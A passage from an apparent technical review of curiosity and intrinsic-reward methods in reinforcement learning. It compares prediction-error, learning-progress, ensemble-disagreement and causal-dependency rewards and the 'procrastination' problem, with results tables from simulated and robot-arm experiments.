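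*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a simulated game in which the agent has to swing a ball into a cup. The planner often planned to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup, and the learned model frequently overestimated the reward. Mean squared error was a poor predictor of how well planning would work. The paper attributes these failures less to modelling contact than to planners exploiting errors near abrupt changes, so adding more examples of contact might not be enough.

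More data did help in Sommer and Schilling's *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which used a learned model to plan for a simulated arm that had to pick up and move a cube. The model sometimes predicted that the cube would move with the gripper after a missed grasp, and the planner exploited this error. Further training on failed attempts recovered much of the lost performance.

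These experiments were about planning rather than curiosity, but Keller and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem in models trained on data from intrinsically motivated agents. They trained new policies entirely inside the learned models, then trained them further in the real environment. In Craftax, the game of gathering and crafting, up to 50,000 updates inside the model improved the policies' initial performance in the real environment but made them worse at adapting to it afterwards. After 500,000 updates, the initial benefit was gone and adaptation was much worse.

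Keller and colleagues suggest that the models represented familiar situations well but the transitions needed for further progress poorly, and that the policies stuck to what the models got right. They did not measure the models' errors on those transitions. In a simpler walking task, more training inside the model improved both initial performance and adaptation.

### Reusing a curious agent's data for other tasks

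Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, so researchers can use it to test exploration data directly. They let an agent explore without a task, label the recorded transitions with the rewards of a task chosen later, and measure how well a policy trained on this data performs.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, did this with eight exploration methods and a random policy, under the name ExORL. For a simulated two-legged walker, a single dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking. Data from the intrinsic curiosity module, which rewards prediction error in learned features, gave the best results on large datasets, while data from a method that learns distinct skills did best on small ones.

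On a simulated Jaco arm, by contrast, data from a random policy trained a better reaching policy than data from any of the eight exploration methods. Yarats and colleagues attribute this to over-exploration: the exploring agents moved the arm outside the workspace, where there was little reward, while the random policy kept the hand near its starting position. Broad coverage can thus leave too little data where a particular task needs it.

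Policies trained only on later parts of the curious agent's data did worse than those trained on all of it. The agent's behaviour may have narrowed over time, but the later parts also contained less data, which could explain the result by itself.

Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison and found that random data did almost as well on average as data from curious agents, but the results differed greatly between tasks. The table gives median scores for four of their 14 tasks, with five million transitions per dataset. The planning agent used random network distillation as its reward. The last column is for an agent that collected its data while learning the task.

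| Task | Random | Planning agent | Best agent without a task | Agent with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup, sparse reward | 0 | 939 | 965 | 975 |
| Reaching a small target, sparse reward | 261 | 411 | 962 | 975 |
| Turning an object with a finger, sparse reward | 691 | 595 | 954 | 968 |
| Walking | 147 | 97 | 456 | 980 |

For each task except walking, at least one dataset collected without a task was nearly as good as the task-specific one. But the best agent for a task could only be identified afterward. The planning agent did best on average among the exploring agents at this dataset size, yet it did worse than random on two of these four tasks. Lambert and colleagues also found that a dataset's size predicted the performance of the policy trained on it better than the dataset's rewards did.

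Most of these tasks depend on controlling the agent's own body, which moves in nearly every transition. Skewed exploration therefore probably does less harm here than it would on a table with several objects, where an agent can collect millions of transitions and hardly touch one of the objects. Neither study measured which interactions were missing from the data.

Later work has also found large benefits from some curious agents' data. Keller and colleagues kept the model and data from exploration in Craftax, trained a new policy, and gave it 500,000 steps of practice. The best reward, which combines short-term and long-term novelty, led to a score of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. Before any practice, though, the best policy reached only 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task.

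An agent can collect a good dataset without ending up with a good final policy. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, point out that an agent may discover many places during training and still end up with a policy that stays in a small area. Its dataset would still include all those places, even though the agent no longer visits them all.

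Some claims about skewed data remain predictions. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) trained its methods on varied datasets collected with random network distillation. It predicts that they would perform poorly with data that covers only part of the environment, such as data from a robot with limited freedom of movement, but it did not test this.

Mixing datasets may reduce the damage. Yarats and colleagues combined exploratory data with data from an agent that had learned one task. When a quarter of the mixture was exploratory, a standard learning algorithm did nearly as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. *R900* (2025), a study of 900 hours of robot data, found that random motor commands helped balance the data and might reduce the strong bias in data from fully autonomous policies.

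### A reward that changed a robot's visual experience

A skewed dataset can still be better than the alternatives. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model to compress and reconstruct camera images from a simulated robot arm that chose its own movements. A second model predicted how the compressed image would change after each action. The researchers compared rewards based on the two models' errors, using 3,000 separate test images of the robot in random positions.

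| How the arm chose its actions | Reconstruction error after 10 million steps (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 |
| Reward for image error | 3.24 |
| Reward for prediction error | 3.12 |
| Reward for both | 3.02 |
| Reward for both, with prediction error adjusted | 2.77 |

The adjusted version rewarded prediction error only when it was higher than a third network predicted for that situation and action. It cut the reconstruction error by 14.5% compared with rewarding image error alone. That reduction is well beyond the variation across three random seeds, where the standard deviation was about 2% of the mean for image error alone and 4% for the adjusted reward. The 3.7% advantage of prediction error alone is less certain.

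The adjustment also changed how the arm moved. In sample recordings, adding the raw prediction error led to large, jerky actions. Zarifis and colleagues explain that large actions change the image more, so they tend to cause larger prediction errors whether or not they teach the vision model much. With the adjustment, the movements were smoother but still varied. This evidence is qualitative, since they did not publish a measure of smoothness for each reward.

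The arm rewarded for both raw errors moved jerkily, but it produced better training data than the arm rewarded for image error alone. A vision model needs training images of the arm in many positions, and large movements provide them. The same data could be much less useful for learning what happens when the gripper gently touches an object.

Zarifis and colleagues then put objects in the scene and continued training for a million steps. With the adjusted reward, the arm moved objects more than 5 cm about 18% more often than with image error alone, and the largest movements were nearly 50% longer. On test images with objects, the reconstruction error was 17% lower on the objects and 24% lower on the robot.

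Part of this advantage could have come from a better vision model at the start. To check, Zarifis and colleagues gave the arm rewarded for image error the same initial vision model. Its final error was still 5.2% higher than that of the arm with the adjusted reward, which suggests that the new data helped too. The experiments show better image reconstruction, but Zarifis and colleagues left tests on planning and manipulation to future work.

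### When the agent's representation changes too

When an agent learns its own representation of the world, skewed data can also change what counts as new or surprising. Mantiuk and colleagues studied this with Dreamer, an agent that learns a compact code for what it sees and predicts how that code will change. They calculated the intrinsic rewards from this code, so the data shaped the code, the code shaped the reward, and the reward shaped which data the agent collected next.

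One agent received a reward for reaching states whose codes had rarely occurred. As the model trained, a few details of the codes kept changing, so familiar places still counted as new. The agent could collect reward without going anywhere, and its observations and actions were the least varied of any agent's.

By contrast, in a world where walls moved at random, the information-gain agent fixated on the random movements, so its observations were highly varied but it rarely reached the goal. A dataset can therefore look diverse and still contain little of what a later task needs.

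The way Mantiuk and colleagues calculated information gain helps explain the fixation. They compared the code the model predicted with the code it assigned after seeing the next image. If a wall moves at random, the next image always contains something the model could not have predicted, so the reward stays high even after the model has learned the odds, much as prediction error would.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested how well the agents reached goals in new layouts after exploring without a task. Novelty and information gain prepared them best for predictable worlds, while empowerment had an advantage in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone. But these tests compared whole agents, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the changing code.

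Keller and colleagues separated the two influences a little further by not letting the rewards train the model directly. The type of representation still mattered. In Craftax, curiosity rewards worked best with a model that learned to reconstruct images, while rewards for control and for distinct skills worked better with models that did not.

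## Does rewarding progress or model disagreement solve it?

Rewarding learning progress or ensemble disagreement can keep an agent from getting stuck on pure randomness, but it probably solves only part of the procrastination problem. A progress reward is higher when the model's predictions improve, and a disagreement reward is higher where several models make different predictions. Neither reliably leads an agent to an object it has never touched, and an agent can keep improving at one activity for a long time before turning to another.

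### The drop in error after one update

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* writes a simple version of his idea as

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁),

where e is the model's error on the transition the agent has just seen, θₜ is the model before it trains on that transition, and θₜ₊₁ is the model after one training step. The agent doesn't have to estimate anything. It only has to run the updated model once more on the same transition.

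Almost any model improves on an example it has just trained on, even when the outcome is random. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, with a single number m, and after each toss moves m a tenth of the way towards the outcome x. Its error falls from |x − m| to 0.9|x − m|, so the reward is 0.1|x − m|. With m near 0.5, the agent earns about 0.05 per toss for as long as it continues. In this simple case, the progress reward is the raw error divided by ten, so it ranks activities in the same order as the raw error.

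In the grid world that *Curiosity-Critic* used, rewarding one-step progress worked much better than rewarding raw error, with a final model error of 2.94 compared with 7.11. But an agent that moved at random did better still, at 2.35. The paper explains that a single update to a neural network can cut the error sharply on any transition, whether or not there is anything to learn from it.

### Comparing the model with an older version

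Kim and colleagues start from the reward a designer would ideally want,

r = L(θ) − L(θ′),

where θ and θ′ are the model before and after it trains on new data, and L is its average error over everything it is supposed to predict. This reward would count neglected objects. If a model had not learned how a fixed cube blocks a gripper, that failure would be part of L, and the agent would earn a reward for any contact that helped correct it. But an agent in an unknown environment has no test set that covers everything, and testing the model on a large set after every step would take too long.

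Their substitute, γ-Progress, compares two versions of the model on data the agent has recently collected:

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new).

After each training step, the old version's weights move slightly towards those of the new one:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new.

Here γ is a smoothing factor rather than the discount factor. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.9995, so the old version lags by roughly 2,000 training steps. The agent stores only two models. Storing a copy from every past step would need far more memory, and they found it impractical to go back more than three steps that way. The model and its version from one step earlier were often too similar to produce a useful reward.

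Kim and colleagues tested γ-Progress with the agent that stood in the middle of a room and chose which of four quadrants to watch. In one version of the room, the quadrants held a still object, one that moved back and forth, one that moved at random, and one or two that behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing or hiding. In the other, three quadrants held random movers. They repeated each test with eight variants of the lifelike behaviour. The table gives the final model's accuracy (the inverse of its error) relative to that of an agent that turned at random.

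| Reward | Mixed room | Mostly random room | Variants in which the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous step | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The advantage of γ-Progress over prediction error is large, but its size is uncertain. The averages of 7.83 and 13.79 have standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, and Kim and colleagues reported the best five of ten runs.

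### Estimating the earlier error

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, which replaces the old model with an estimate of the error it would have made. The prediction model trains at regular intervals. A second network, the error model g, learns from a record of the prediction model's errors before its latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE,

where o is the current observation, a is the action, and MSE is the current model's mean squared error in predicting the next observation. The error model estimates the logarithm of the earlier error, so the reward is positive if the current model does better than the previous one would be expected to do.

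With a random television, the current error varies by chance, but g learns its average. The reward therefore averages about zero once the model has stopped improving. The paper proves that a comparison with one sampled version of the model, without this averaging, can be negative even when the model has learned something.

It also relates the reward to information gain, meaning how much the data change the probabilities assigned to possible models. If observation noise has a fixed bell-curve distribution and some further assumptions hold, the reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The paper calls the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but these results don't guarantee that a transition with a larger reward is more informative.

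In the test with handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of transition differently.

The paper also compared how many of the 2,176 possible states in a three-room 3D maze each agent reached. The progress agent reached the most states both when a wall showed flickering noise (1,434) and when one of the agent's own actions brought up a random picture (1,340). Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance in time from remembered observations reached 1,276 states, about as many as the progress agent.

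This robustness came with weaker exploration in a noise-free simulation of a car in a valley. The progress agent covered 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement and for prediction error in learned features each covered 91%. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and produced a random observation, coverage fell to 67% for progress, 61% for disagreement and 13% for prediction error. The collapse for prediction error is reliable, but the difference between progress and disagreement under noise is not, given five runs each and a standard deviation of almost 15 points for the progress agent.

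### Estimating the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* begins with a more ambitious reward, the improvement over every transition the agent has seen so far:

rₜ = Σ [e(i | θₜ) − e(i | θₜ₊₁)],

where the sum runs over all transitions i up to time t. This matters because training on a new transition can make the model worse at predicting older ones, and the sum would count that loss. But the agent would have to test its model on its whole history after every step, so the total amount of computation would grow with the square of the number of steps.

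The sum becomes much simpler without discounting. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 5 when the agent sees it, then 4, 2 and 2 after the next three updates. The improvements are 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the starting error minus the final one, 5 − 2 = 3. The same cancellation happens for every transition. The agent can therefore receive the whole amount at once, if it can estimate the final error:

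r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e∞(s, a),

where e∞ is the average error that will remain after training. Raw prediction error is the special case in which e∞ is zero. One-step progress is the case in which the error after a single update stands in for e∞.

*Curiosity-Critic* estimates e∞ with another network, the critic, which learns to predict the model's error just after each update. The critic's task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict. It can also generalize to similar transitions.

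The test used a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The model had to predict the pattern from the cell's row and column. The table gives averages over five runs of 35,000 steps.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
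|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | About 0% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

The critic's estimate of the error floor for the random cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. With the critic, the model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress.

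The time the agent spends in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results. A simpler critic, which kept a separate running average for each cell, led to a final error of 1.91, although the agent spent only 32.0% of its late steps in that half. One-step progress produced the same share but did much worse. It presumably also matters when the agent visits the learnable cells and how evenly.

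The grid also made random movement unusually effective, because it had no obstacles and the agent started next to the learnable half. The paper has no results from a larger environment. It left out ensembles because they need several models.

### Why disagreement fades where error does not

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models on the agent's experience. The models started with different random weights, and each trained on its own random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

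r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where fᵢ is one model's prediction of the next state and f̄ is the average prediction.

The models have little data from places the agent has rarely visited, so their different starting weights and samples lead to different predictions. The predictions converge as the agent collects more data there. This happens even if the outcome is random, because minimising squared error trains all five models to predict the same average outcome.

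For a fair coin scored 0 or 1, the average outcome is 0.5. If each model predicts the mean of a random resample of n tosses, the variance between the models is about 0.25/n, or 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.0025 after 100. The average squared prediction error never falls below 0.25, because even the best prediction, 0.5, misses every toss by 0.5.

The same argument applies to error from hidden causes, such as a cube's unseen velocity. The models in an ensemble can still agree on the average outcome, so this part of the error should stop attracting the agent.

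However, the models converge only if they have enough data and train well. In Kim and colleagues' room, the three models did not converge on a prediction for the randomly moving objects, and the agent kept watching those objects. Disagreement worked better in Pathak and colleagues' experiments. In the maze with a television and a remote control, their disagreement agent learned to reach the goal faster than a prediction-error agent, and without the television the two did about equally well. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.

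### A real robot arm

Pathak and colleagues recognized that a curious robot can also get stuck on something that isn't random. In their example, a robot arm plays with a bunch of keys whose motion is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and never try other objects. This is procrastination, although they did not call it that or test this case.

Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement reward on a physical Sawyer arm with three objects on a table. For each action, the robot chose a point on the table, an angle, and whether to push or grasp. It learned to interact with objects from fewer than 1,000 examples. After 700 actions of training, they tested it on objects it had not seen before. It touched them in about 67% of 80 actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

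The difference between 67% and 1% can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the two policies were also trained differently. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so the robot can calculate it before acting and directly work out how to change an action to increase it. Pathak and colleagues trained the disagreement policy this way, but trained the prediction-error policy with a standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn from rewards after each action. In a simulation where both policies sought disagreement, the direct method learned about ten times as fast as the standard one.

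The experiment also measured only how often the robot touched any object, so an arm that pushed the same one every time would have scored 100%. And since each action could start anywhere on the table, reaching a different object took no extra actions, and the robot never had to give up a long run of rewards to get there.

### Free play with structured models

Sancaktar and colleagues' object-based agent was rewarded for disagreement among its five models, each a graph neural network. One part of the network calculates how two objects affect each other, and another uses those effects to predict how an object will move. The same calculation applies to every object, so what the model learns about one block carries over to the others. The agent simulated many sequences of 30 actions, chose one with high total disagreement, carried out the first action in that sequence, and planned again.

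The robot arm played with four blocks in this way for 600,000 steps, or about six and a half hours of robot time. Sancaktar and colleagues then tested the planner on new tasks without further training. The table gives success rates with four blocks. Stacking counted as a success only if all four blocks formed one tower. For the other tasks, the rate is the share of blocks the arm handled successfully.

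| Task | Models with separate objects | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 97% | 83% |
| Throw to a target | 61% | 32% |
| Flip | 88% | 25% |
| Stack | 2% | 0% |

Stacking worked with fewer blocks. The arm succeeded 91% of the time with two blocks and 27% with three.

The data were useful even without these models. Sancaktar and colleagues trained new policies on 500,000 recorded steps from their simulated playground with the sliding ball. The policy trained on the structured agent's data moved an object to a target 90% of the time. The success rate was 20% with data from a planning agent that used ordinary networks, and 6% with data from an agent trained on prediction error.

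These comparisons change the planner and the model along with the reward. A narrower comparison kept the planner and the structured models but replaced disagreement with random network distillation. The arm then held blocks in the air more often but moved and flipped them less. It became about as good at picking up and placing blocks as it had been with disagreement, but worse at throwing and flipping them. The extra time spent holding blocks evidently did not produce a better model overall.

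### Objects the agent has never touched

Disagreement has an advantage over progress because an agent can estimate it for actions it has never tried, but can measure progress only after its model has made errors and reduced them. A planner that predicts high disagreement around an untouched cube can steer the agent toward it. An agent rewarded for progress has to reach the cube by chance, as the robot dog on a playmat did through random actions.

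But models that have no data on contacts may all be wrong in the same way. Sancaktar and colleagues mapped the disagreement for different positions of the ball in the playground. Early in training, the ordinary networks had little data on collisions with objects, and they all wrongly predicted that the ball would pass straight through them. The structured models made a similar mistake about one of the walls. After 25 rounds of training, they had hardly any data from there and all predicted that nothing special would happen.

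On a table with a fixed cube, the error that would matter most is one that all the models share. If they have learned only from free movement, each may predict that the gripper will continue through the cube. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the agent has no reason to go to the cube. Giving the models different starting weights may prevent this false agreement, but isn't guaranteed to.

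Sharing knowledge between objects could have the same effect. After the agent plays with a movable cube, all the structured models might predict that a fixed cube of the same shape will move too. Sancaktar and colleagues gave the models in the playground a label for each type of object. This should help once the agent has touched an object of each type, but the models can't use the label to predict how an untouched type behaves.

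When the agent first collides with something by chance, γ-Progress gives it almost no reward, because neither version of the model has learned from a collision yet. *Curiosity-Critic*'s reward for the same collision is large if the critic predicts a small error there.

With Learning Progress Monitoring, a first collision could earn a negative reward. Suppose the model's predictions are usually off by 1 mm, and g predicts the same error for a collision, but the actual error is 30 mm. The reward is log 1² − log 30² ≈ −6.8. If the agent then collides once per update while its error falls back to 1 mm, those rewards total 6.8, which only offsets the initial penalty. This example is calculated from the formula, and the researchers did not report such a case. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, they saw the reward jump when the agent entered a new part of the game, so any initial penalty there was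 small or brief.

Even a perfect measure of information would not guarantee good exploration. Viteri and colleagues built an environment where a policy can maximise a reward for information gain yet learn less than another policy about what different courses of action would have revealed.

### Slow but steady progress

A prediction-error agent can stay on one activity forever if its error there never falls below a certain level. A progress reward prevents this, but the agent still puts off other activities while it is improving at the current one, and the progress reward may make that delay longer.

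Suppose the model's error on a pushed cube falls by 0.00003 with each training step. Two versions of the model 2,000 steps apart then differ by about 0.06, and γ-Progress gives the agent this amount as a reward each time it pushes the cube. The agent has no experience of progress on the other cubes. If its policy assigns zero value to untried activities, it will keep pushing the same cube as long as the reward is above zero, even if the model would learn much more from a few contacts with the others.

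The logarithm in Learning Progress Monitoring can prolong this. A fall in squared error from 0.5 to 0.25 earns a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.002 to 0.001. If each update halves the error, the reward stays at 0.69 even though the improvements soon become too small to matter. The reward stops only when training can't reduce the error any further.

*Curiosity-Critic*'s reward shrinks with the learnable part of the error, so the agent has less incentive to refine predictions that are already good. Its weakness is that the critic is trained on the error that remains after a single model update. If the model learns an object slowly, that error is almost as large as it was before the update. The critic may classify most of it as irreducible, and the agent would then stop exploring the object too early.

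Disagreement also lasts as long as the models are still learning. A bunch of keys could keep five networks disagreeing for a long time, because small differences in what they have learned lead to different predictions. If the networks eventually agreed on an average, the agent would leave the keys sooner than one rewarded for raw error, but none of these experiments measured how much sooner.

| Reward | First contact with an object | Slow improvement on a familiar object | Random outcome after long training |
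|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Usually high | Falls slowly to a floor | Stays high |
| γ-Progress | About zero | Positive while the model improves | About zero |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Possibly negative | Positive, and constant if the error keeps halving | About zero |
| *Curiosity-Critic* | Usually high | Positive, unless the critic mistakes it for noise | About zero |
| Ensemble disagreement | High, unless the models share the same mistake | Positive while the models differ | About zero if the models converge |

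Most of these entries follow from the formulas. Experiments support the last column well for progress and less consistently for disagreement.

None of these studies tests procrastination directly. A direct test would give the agent several objects, one of them learnable but slow to learn, and record how often the agent touched each one under different rewards. It would also need to run long enough to distinguish a delay from a permanent fixation. Wang and colleagues, who described the arm that neglected two cubes, did not try progress or disagreement rewards in that setup.

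Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they recorded what the agent watched over time. With γ-Progress, it often turned to the lifelike behaviour early and lost interest as its predictions became accurate, as an agent that isn't procrastinating should. But the agent could turn by up to 96 degrees in one step, so it gave up almost no reward by looking elsewhere, and the objects kept moving whether or not it did anything. An arm may have to give up many rewarding steps to reach another object, and it learns how that object blocks its movement only by running into it.

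Sancaktar and colleagues recorded how much time their agent spent moving each of four objects. Their prediction-error agent hardly touched any of them, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding model disagreement instead would keep an agent from concentrating on one object.

### A curiosity reward that faded too early

A reward can also disappear before the agent has finished exploring. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found this in agents built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Before each action, the agent describes in words what it expects to happen. A small network, the projector, converts the agent's internal representation of this description into a prediction of the next image's visual features. The agent receives the prediction error as a reward on top of its task rewards.

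The projector quickly learned to match superficial features of the images, so the error fell and the reward faded while the agent still had much to discover. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". When the error levels off, they reset the projector to random weights but keep what the agent's visual system has learned. The reset raises the error, which restores the reward for exploring.

The tests covered puzzles, indoor navigation, robot manipulation and a drawing task. With detailed task rewards, the method raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.86. With sparser rewards, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 61% to 74%. Without the resets, the agent learned well at first but fell behind later in training.

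A reset restores the reward everywhere, including in situations the agent had already mastered. It can restart stalled exploration, but it doesn't direct the agent to situations it has neglected.

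## Does rewarding new dependencies solve it?

Rewarding an agent for discovering which things influence each other removes much of the incentive to procrastinate. Once the agent's model includes the fact that pushing a cube moves it, further pushes earn little reward, even if the model still predicts the cube's path badly. But most of these rewards appear only after the agent has made some contact with objects, and they can run out before it has learned what contact does. Some related methods reward the agent for having influence, whether or not it learns anything new, and these could also cause procrastination.

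### The gap between two predictors

PredDiff, the reward that led to the most accurate graphs in the robot-arm experiment, compares two predictions of the same event. The full predictor uses the action and every variable, while the causal predictor uses only the dependencies found so far. Wang and colleagues set the reward for each transition to

r = tanh( τ Σⱼ log [ p_full(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p_causal(s′ⱼ | parents of j) ] ),

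where s′ⱼ is the next value of variable j, the parents of j are the inputs with an edge to it in the current graph, and τ is a scaling factor. The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

Each logarithm is the causal predictor's surprisal minus the full predictor's. Average surprisal is the entropy of the outcome plus the predictor's divergence from the true probabilities p, so the average difference for one variable is

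[H(p) + D(p ‖ p_causal)] − [H(p) + D(p ‖ p_full)] = D(p ‖ p_causal) − D(p ‖ p_full).

The entropy cancels. If the graph has every edge into the variable, both predictors have all the relevant information and, with enough training, reach the true probabilities. The ratio is then 1 for every outcome, however surprising, and its logarithm is 0. If an edge is missing, the full predictor can still reach the true probabilities but the causal predictor cannot, so the logarithm becomes positive on average.

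For example, suppose an agent can toss a fair coin or press a switch that turns on a light only if a lever is up. The lever is up half the time, and the graph has no edge from the lever to the light. The causal predictor gives the light a probability of 1/2, while a trained full predictor gives the actual result a probability of 1. With τ = 1, each press earns a reward of tanh(ln 2) = 0.6. The coin earns nothing, because both predictors give heads a probability of 1/2. If the reward were the causal predictor's surprisal, both activities would earn the same amount, about 0.69 nats. Once the graph includes the edge from the lever to the light, pressing the switch earns nothing either.

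Errors from a weak model should mostly cancel as well. On the robot arm's table, neither predictor is given the red cube's velocity, so both should make similar errors. Once the graph includes the red cube's dependencies, the arm should gain little reward from pushing it, and so lose little by leaving. Even a small reward for touching the green cube could then make it worthwhile to move there.

PredDiff may also restore edges that drop out of the graph. If contacts with the green cube become too small a share of the data, its edge to the gripper's position can disappear. The causal predictor then predicts the gripper's position without the green cube's, and collisions become rewarding again. But the incentive ends once the edge returns, so the reward may produce barely enough contacts to detect the dependency. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has shown it.

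The reward does not directly reveal false edges, because the causal predictor can use the same irrelevant variable as the full predictor. The reward can also be positive when no edge is missing. To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues included the causal predictor's training term in only one of every ten updates, so this predictor may sometimes do worse just because it has had less training.

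A large τ can make the average reward negative when an edge is missing. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, which the full predictor predicts correctly, while the causal predictor gives it 10%. The average log ratio is about 0.31. With τ = 5, the tanh function maps the large positive log ratio when the event happens to nearly 1, and the smaller negative one when it doesn't to nearly −1. The negative value is more common, so the average reward is about −0.18.

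### Contacts the agent has not yet made

PredDiff's main weakness is that it can't reward a dependency until the full predictor has learned about it. Before that predictor has learned what the lever does, both predictors give the light a probability of 1/2, and pressing the switch produces no reward. Similarly, when a gripper first hits a fixed cube, both predictors may predict that the gripper will keep moving. A prediction-error method would reward that first collision, but PredDiff rewards collisions only after the full predictor has learned from earlier ones.

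The agent therefore needs another way to make its first contacts. Wang and colleagues gave the robot arm its ready-made skills because exploring a whole manipulation environment was still a difficult research problem, separate from the one they were studying.

An agent can also test dependencies it only suspects. Annabi (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Causal World Models*, describes an agent that stores a probability for each possible edge. It samples several graphs from these probabilities and simulates possible courses of action under each. It then estimates how its beliefs about the edges would change if another graph's predictions came true. One version of the reward favours actions that would change these beliefs a lot, and another favours actions that would make them less ambiguous.

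Annabi tested this in a small grid world where the agent turned green in a healing area and gained health while it was green. The agent first learned through random actions how to move and where it turned green. Annabi then added the health variable and gave every new edge a probability of 0.5. Averaged over 100 runs, the agent took about ten episodes with either reward to discover that its colour affected its health, while an agent acting at random took longer.

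This agent could plan its experiment because it already knew how to turn green. A robot arm would need a model good enough to simulate reaching the fixed cube before it could plan to test whether the cube blocks the arm. The number of possible graphs also grows quickly with the number of possible edges, so with the 552 on the robot arm's table, sampling a few graphs would cover only a tiny fraction.

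### Uncertainty about whether objects interact

ELDEN (Exploration via Local Dependencies) rewards uncertainty about which dependencies are active at a given moment. For instance, a pot can move a meatball only while the two are touching. PredDiff's graph would include this dependency all the time.

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained five models to predict what would happen next. For each model, they measured how much a small change in one object's current state would change the prediction for another object. The model marks an active edge from object i to object j if

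|∂p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ≥ ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold. During training, a penalty on large sensitivities discourages the models from relying on inputs they don't need.

Each model thus produces a graph with a 1 for every active edge and a 0 for every other. The intrinsic reward is the variance of each edge across the five models, averaged over all edges. If two of the five models assign an edge a 1, its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If all five assign it the same value, the variance is zero.

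In Wang, Hu and colleagues' kitchen example, a curious agent keeps rolling the meatball. ELDEN's models may soon agree that the pot moves the meatball while still predicting different paths for it. An ordinary reward for ensemble disagreement would reward those differences, but ELDEN does not. The agent therefore has a reason to test whether the stove affects the meatball too.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ELDEN in four simulated environments, where the agent received a task reward only for completing a whole sequence of steps. They compared ELDEN with rewards for prediction error, ensemble disagreement and influencing objects, and with no intrinsic reward.

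| Environment | Task | F1 score for detecting active edges | Learning the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing | Take a frozen fish from a refrigerator and put it in a sink | 0.57 | ELDEN succeeded, but prediction error learned faster |
| CarWash | Soak a rag, clean a car, then wash the rag with soap | 0.66 | Only ELDEN succeeded |
| 2D Minecraft | Build a bridge and tools to collect a gem | Not reported | Only ELDEN succeeded |
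| Robot kitchen | Melt butter in a pot, then cook a meatball | 0.25 | Only ELDEN succeeded |

In the last three environments, the other agents never completed the task and so received no task reward. This makes the comparison there a fairly direct test of what each intrinsic reward could achieve alone. The comparison does not show whether the prediction-error agent failed because it procrastinated, since it could also have been bad at finding long sequences of steps.

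In the harder environments, ELDEN usually succeeded in two of three runs and failed to find a good policy in the third. In CarWash, a badly chosen threshold could make the method fail completely.

The F1 score of 0.25 in the kitchen is weak. It could mean, for example, that only a quarter of the marked edges were active and that the models found only a quarter of the active ones. At most 3% of the possible edges were active at a given moment, so marking every edge would have scored below 0.06. ELDEN did better, but its score used the best possible threshold, and its training data came from a script designed to expose every dependency.

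Even so, ELDEN learned the kitchen task. Its reward may work without accurate graphs if the models disagree at useful moments. A detector based on the same kind of log ratio as PredDiff scored slightly better, at 0.28, and the agent also succeeded in the kitchen when this detector supplied the reward. But the more objects there are, the more computation the detector needs relative to ELDEN.

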